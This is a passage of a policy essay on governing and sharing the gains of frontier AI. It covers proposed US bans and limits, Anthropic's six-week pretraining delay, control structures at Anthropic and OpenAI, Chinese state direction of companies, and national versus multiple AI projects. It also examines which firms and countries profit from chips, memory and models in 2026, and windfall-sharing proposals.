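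Congress could go further and ban some AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

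Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto a ban, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so this distinction would be hard to define in a statute and harder for outsiders to check.

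Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation to regulate AI development without stopping it. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, rules on the pace of frontier development, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. If the evaluators reported to government, they could shift more power to it than the other measures, because officials would no longer have to rely on a company's own account of its unreleased models. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators.

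### Voluntary delays and proposed limits

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls this delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by about 30% in six weeks.

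Anthropic's delay will probably have little effect on the field as a whole. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have not stopped.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities. This could matter more in an intelligence explosion, because it slows the software loop directly. The wait would lengthen a three-month cycle by about 15% and a one-month cycle by nearly half. But the company could abandon the wait just when it set the company back the most.

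The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want all developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They suggest using Pachocki's published measure of text prediction. Kaplan objects that developers could easily game it and would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

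A company can slow its AI development without permission, but companies would probably need the government's help to slow down together. Someone would have to check that each company kept to the agreement, and competitors that jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law.

### Who decides inside a company

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public leaves outside shareholders with almost no control. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They keep this power even if they give away their other shares, and lose it only if the holding company has fewer than three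 of them left for 90 days.

Amodei and his managers decide day to day what Anthropic's chips and models do. The trust could stop them by electing directors willing to replace the chief executive, but the trustees would first have to learn that something was wrong, and during a fast software explosion they might learn too late. The founders cannot choose most of the board themselves, so anyone who wanted lasting control of Anthropic would need both the managers and the trustees to support them, or at least not to act against them.

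OpenAI relies on a non-profit instead. Under its October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it received only about 26% of the shares. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. This makes the foundation well informed but less independent than Anthropic's trust, because most of its directors are supervising decisions they helped approve.

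OpenAI's history also shows that formal control may not be enough. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. If AI did most of the work, employees would lose this influence, and the outcome would depend more on whose instructions the research models followed.

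### How China directs its companies

Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist their government. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and large private companies have Communist Party committees. Since 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. State-backed funds have also bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of technology companies, including a ByteDance stake that came with a board seat.

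The Chinese government has shown it will overrule even very powerful companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had no realistic chance of reversing the decision in court, while Anthropic won at least a partial victory over the Pentagon.

Chinese officials can direct companies more freely than American officials can, and could probably pool several companies' chips faster, but they depend just as much on engineers to make their plans work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Technical problems delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

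### One project or several

A government could try to take control of AI development by merging the leading developers into one national project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work.

The best argument for a single project is that it could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor. If Anthropic delays its work by six weeks, it cannot stop OpenAI from using that time to get ahead, but the director of a merged project could pause all the work at once. The government could also protect one organisation's secrets more thoroughly than those of five.

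The same merger would allow much faster AI progress. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the compute frontier developers used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last two columns apply the growth equation from the two-firm illustration, assuming equally good software.

| Project | Compute | Speed relative to OpenAI if researchers duplicate no work (λ = 1) | Speed if they duplicate a lot (λ = 0.5) |
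|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 1.74 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 4.51 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Those three, Meta and xAI | 6.13 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The largest of these projects would have had nearly six times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined. China would have good reason to fear the project, even if its director said it would go slowly, and it would be an obvious target for the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

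An advantage of having several AI projects is that no one group has the strongest AI to itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively opposed centralisation for this reason in a 2024 essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*. By nonplus's estimates, an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company is one of the most likely routes to extreme power, and a national project would create something very close to such an alliance.

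Amodei adds that competition can spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the policy. Staying ahead strengthens this influence, but he admits that it also speeds up the field. This approach works better for policies that attract staff or customers than for expensive ones like a long pause.

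Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree partly about how soon researchers will learn to align much more capable systems, and neither can yet demonstrate the answer.

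An international project would go further than an agreement to slow down, because its members would share the resulting AI and have less reason to race. Forethought has suggested Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model. The United States initially owned about 61% of it, while other members gained access to technology that few could have built alone. A similar project could offer the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea a share in return for their part in the chip supply chain.

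Including China would be much harder. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump has refused to go further.

For now, the case for keeping several companies under common rules is stronger than the case for merging them. Embedded evaluators and legal limits on the pace of development could achieve part of the slowdown expected from a single project, while leaving courts, customers and competitors able to resist abuse. The case for merging would be stronger if companies kept evading such rules, or if one company was about to get so far ahead that the others could no longer restrain it. An international project needs more preparation. Intelsat's founders, for example, started with an interim agreement in 1964, and their permanent one did not take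 effect until 1973.

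## Who gains from control of each input

To steer AI progress, a company has to be able to direct or withhold an input, whereas to profit from it, a company has to own something that buyers need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The memory maker SK Hynix earned more than twice as much operating profit as Amazon in the third quarter of 2026, but it has no say in how anyone uses the chips that contain its memory. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter, yet it decides what its models work on.

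### Why the scarcest input earns the most

When a product needs several inputs, most of the surplus (the value of the product minus the cost of making it) tends to go to whoever owns the input that is scarcest and hardest to replace. The economist David Ricardo explained farm rents this way in 1817. Fertile land was scarce and farmers competed for it, so when food prices rose, landowners could raise rents and take most of the gain. If an input stops being scarce, the surplus moves to the owner of the next scarcest one.

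80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker, worth perhaps $20 an hour. Who gains the $18 difference depends on what is scarce.

If there is far more of this work than the world's chips can do, and several developers have equally good models, the developers outbid one another for chips until the rent is close to $20. The chip owners then keep the $18. If chips are plentiful but only one company has a capable model, chip owners compete to rent to it at about $2. The company charges customers just under $20, because their alternative is to pay a person, and it keeps the $18. If chips are plentiful and many equally good models compete, the price falls to about $2 and customers keep the $18.

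A leading developer usually has some competition. Suppose its model does $20 worth of work an hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour, and a free open-weight model does $12 worth on the same chip. A customer gains $10 an hour by using the free model, so the leader can charge at most $10 an hour for its own. After paying for the chip, it keeps $8, which is the difference in value between the two models.

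| Situation | Customer pays | Chip owner gains | Developer gains | Customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, several equal models | $20 | $18 | $0 | $0 |
| Plentiful chips, one capable model | $20 | $0 | $18 | $0 |
| Plentiful chips, one leader and a weaker free model | $10 | $0 | $8 | $10 |
| Plentiful chips, many equal models | $2 | $0 | $0 | $18 |
| Scarce chips, one capable model | $20 | Part of $18 | Part of $18 | $0 |

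In the last case, neither side can earn anything without the other, so they have to bargain. A company like Google that had both the chips and the model would not need to bargain.

Chip owners might not keep their gains for long either. A chip that earned $18 an hour above its costs, running 80% of the time for four years, would bring in about $500,000 above its costs in total. Nvidia could raise the price of new chips by nearly that much, and its memory supplier could then raise its prices too. Today's chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, which suggests buyers do not yet expect them to do close to $20 of work every hour.

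If chips became plentiful enough for AI to do all the work of this kind that anyone wanted, the market price of the work would fall from $20 an hour towards $2. Customers would gain, but people who used to do the work would lose most of their income.

### Who made money in 2026

Recent company accounts look most like the case where chips are scarce and several models are similar. The table covers July to September 2026, except for Nvidia, whose quarter ended on 25 October. The figures come from Nvidia's own results; Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*; 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*; Newsroom America (2026), *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*; Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*; and Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

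| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chip design) | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% | 63% |
| SK Hynix (memory) | About $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% | About 47% |
| TSMC (manufacturing) | $46.7 billion | About $27 billion | 59% | About 51% |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% | About 35% |
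| Anthropic (models) | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% | No figure |
| OpenAI (models) | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% | No figure |

OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15%, so the gap between the two developers is wider than the table shows. The two developers also count sales through cloud partners differently.

SK Hynix best illustrates how gains follow a shortage. Its revenue more than quadrupled in a year, and since no memory maker can expand its factories that quickly, most of the increase must have come from higher prices. TSMC would be much harder to replace than SK Hynix, but it earned less than half as much. TSMC may be holding prices down to keep customers loyal, or to avoid giving them a reason to finance a competitor.

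Higher memory prices may also be reducing Nvidia's share. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% next quarter. The cost of introducing a new generation of chips could also explain this drop. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) gives a similar reason for a slight fall in TSMC's gross margin, which is that TSMC shipped more chips made with its newest process.

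SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. It has an interest in saying so, because buyers who believe it will sign longer contracts. Such contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and it would still owe much of that money if demand for AI fell.

The cloud companies are reporting strong results. Google Cloud's sales grew 103% in a year, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). But profit figures spread the cost of a data centre over many years, while the company building it has to pay now. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Over the previous twelve months it spent $42.4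 billion more cash than its business brought in.

Expensive chips can cancel out a developer's gains from fast growth. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute. If that compute had cost half as much, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

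These accounts are weak evidence about how companies will divide the profits of advanced AI, because AI customers do not yet pay for most of the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was less than a quarter of Nvidia's. Advertising and other cloud services pay for some of the chips, but much of the money comes from investors and from cloud companies' savings and borrowing. Hardware suppliers get paid even if AI earns less than these buyers expect.

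### What users gain

Developers have begun to pass some savings on to users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of the third quarter's total. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively. Such revenue figures understate what users gained, because they leave out the benefit of getting a better model at the same price. If developers passed on the full tenfold yearly fall in running costs, a task that costs $10 today would cost $1 next year.

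Open-weight models force leading AI developers to pass on more of their gains to customers. A leader can charge a premium for a new ability only until a free model can do the same work, which currently takes three to ten months. Even customers who never download an open-weight model can negotiate by threatening to switch to one. In an intelligence explosion, though, the same lag would let the leader charge a larger premium.

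Free models also help users less when chips are scarce, because chip owners can charge more. Nvidia therefore has good reason to want models to be free. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

### Which countries earn the money

Companies pay tax mainly in the countries where they record their profits. If an American developer sells its services in Brazil, the United States taxes most of the developer's profit. The US rate is about 14% on much of the income that American companies earn abroad from technology and services. Brazil can tax any extra profit the Brazilian customer makes, at about 34%.

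In the $20 example, a developer with the only capable model would keep all $18, and the US Treasury would collect about $2.50 of it, while Brazil would collect nothing extra on profits. With many competing models, the Brazilian customer would keep the $18 and Brazil could collect about $6. Competition between developers therefore raises more revenue for Brazil than a small tax on American software would. In practice, developers that are still losing money pay little profit tax anywhere.

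Taiwan and South Korea earn far more from AI relative to the size of their economies than the United States does. SK Hynix's operating profit for the quarter was about an eighth of South Korea's average quarterly output in 2025, and TSMC's was about the same share of Taiwan's. Nvidia's was about 1% of American output. South Korea could collect up to $17 billion in tax on SK Hynix's profit for the quarter, before tax credits, at its top corporate rate of about 27.5% including local tax.

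But not all of the profit stays in either country. Foreign investors own about 70% of TSMC. Taiwan's government owns a little over 6%, so its share of the quarter's net profit was about $1.5 billion. South Korea's earnings also depend heavily on memory prices. If those prices halved while SK Hynix's costs and output stayed the same, its operating profit would fall by 63%.

Countries that host data centres receive much less unless they bargain for something better than rent. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a host's power company would receive about 9 cents of the $2 it costs to run a chip for an hour. The country might also collect property tax and get construction work, but a finished data centre employs few people.

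A host country could earn far more from a share of the chips than from supplying their electricity. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the United Arab Emirates was to let American companies use four-fifths of the Nvidia chips it imported and leave a fifth for G42, an Emirati company. If chips were scarce and each earned $18 an hour above its costs, G42's fifth would earn the equivalent of $3.60 an hour for every chip in the country, about 40 times the revenue from electricity.

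Countries with none of the inputs can gain only as users, and some would lose income. The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and other outsourced office work. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the foreign companies that now pay for it would keep most of that money. Cheap models could still help local businesses a great deal. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2026), African developers choose models for practical reasons such as affordability and access, while Washington concentrates on the race to the frontier.

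### Options for middle powers

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada that have some economic or military weight but no frontier developer to rival those of the United States. In *The AI Divide* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. Leicht thinks most countries without their own frontier models will bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits, and he wants middle powers to build such models together.

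A coalition of Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada could afford to start developing frontier AI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which is only 0.2% of those countries' combined output. But if a frontier developer's costs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach 3% of that output within two years. The coalition would also need researchers and chips, and the chips mostly come from Nvidia and require American approval. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up and advises against trying.

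A country could instead import American AI on the best terms it can get. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) takes the American side and compares three strategies for using an early American lead while balancing security against commercial interests. Winter-Levy, Leicht and two colleagues later proposed an American programme to promote AI exports to allies. In *import imperatives*, Leicht discusses how importing countries should respond and warns that AI only superficially resembles earlier digital products.

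The United States could withdraw access, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without exempting allies. A country whose hospitals and ministries depended on those models would have had no time to prepare.

To reduce this risk, a country needs something to offer in return. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that countries concentrate on one or two niches, block foreign takeovers of companies in those niches, and trade what they produce for long-term access to models or compute. This is realistic for the Netherlands or Japan, which already control steps in the chip supply chain. Most countries would have to create such a niche, which might take longer than they have.

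Forethought suggests that countries host secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access. It argues that most of the factories, workers and other things AI needs to be useful are outside the United States, and that much of AI's economic value could therefore arise there too. Hosting also gives the host country physical control over some chips, which is better security than a promise alone.

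For many middle powers, Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent strategy. Alignment could require large concessions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a great power might demand exclusivity, along with resources or manufacturing capacity. In the $20 example, a customer with a free alternative paid $10 an hour, but the leader could charge nearly $20 if the customer's government promised not to use a rival's free model.

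The best time for middle powers to bargain with the United States is probably soon. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window to influence how AI spreads, so it has reason to offer good terms now. Middle powers have reason to accept them before AI and robots can replace what they supply. A sensible deal would place chips on their territory and leave them free to use other models. Building a joint frontier developer makes more sense as insurance against a U.S. refusal, and only for a coalition willing to keep funding it.

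### Proposals to share the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under their illustrative schedule, a company would give away 1% of annual profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company earning $2 trillion a year would give away about $170 billion, or roughly $20 for every person on Earth.

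A clause that applied only to developers could miss the companies that made the money, which in 2026 would have been Nvidia and SK Hynix. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia would owe about $1.4 billion a year under this schedule, while OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing. A tax on all large profits would work better when nobody knows which input will be scarce.

The harder problem is whether a company would keep its promise. If it had promised to share a fifth of its profits, breaking the promise would gain it $10 billion a year on profits of $50 billion, and $200 billion a year on profits of $1 trillion. Better AI would also reduce its need for the employees, suppliers and customers who might punish it for breaking the promise.

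OpenAI has already abandoned one such promise. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, long before any investor's returns came near it, because it needed money from investors who wanted ordinary shares. The non-profit received a large stake in exchange. The public stood to benefit from the cap but, unlike the investors, had nothing it could withhold to influence the decision.

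Public stakes are somewhat stronger because the recipient owns something from the start. One reported suggestion is that developers give 5% of their shares to American funds. If a company earned $1 trillion in a year and paid it all out, the funds would receive $50 billion, or about $150 per American. But managers could keep the profits inside the company, issue new shares to others or move the business to a firm in which the public held no shares. Minority shareholders rely on courts to stop this. The American government could also use taxes or the threat of seizure, while a foreign fund with the same shares would depend on American courts and politicians.

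Guarantees of access could lose their value fastest. A developer might meet the terms of an agreement by supplying last year's model while using a far better one itself. A useful guarantee would have to cover the models the developer uses internally, and someone would need to check that the developer complied. If the developer stopped cooperating, a country with the model's weights and enough chips could at least keep running that model.

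None of these arrangements would bind a company or state that no longer needed anyone else and that no one could force to comply. Recipients would do better to take shares, chips and cash before an intelligence explosion than to rely on a promise of more afterwards. Even these assets would be safe only while governments protected them. A country paid in shares of American companies, for example, would still need the United States to respect its ownership.
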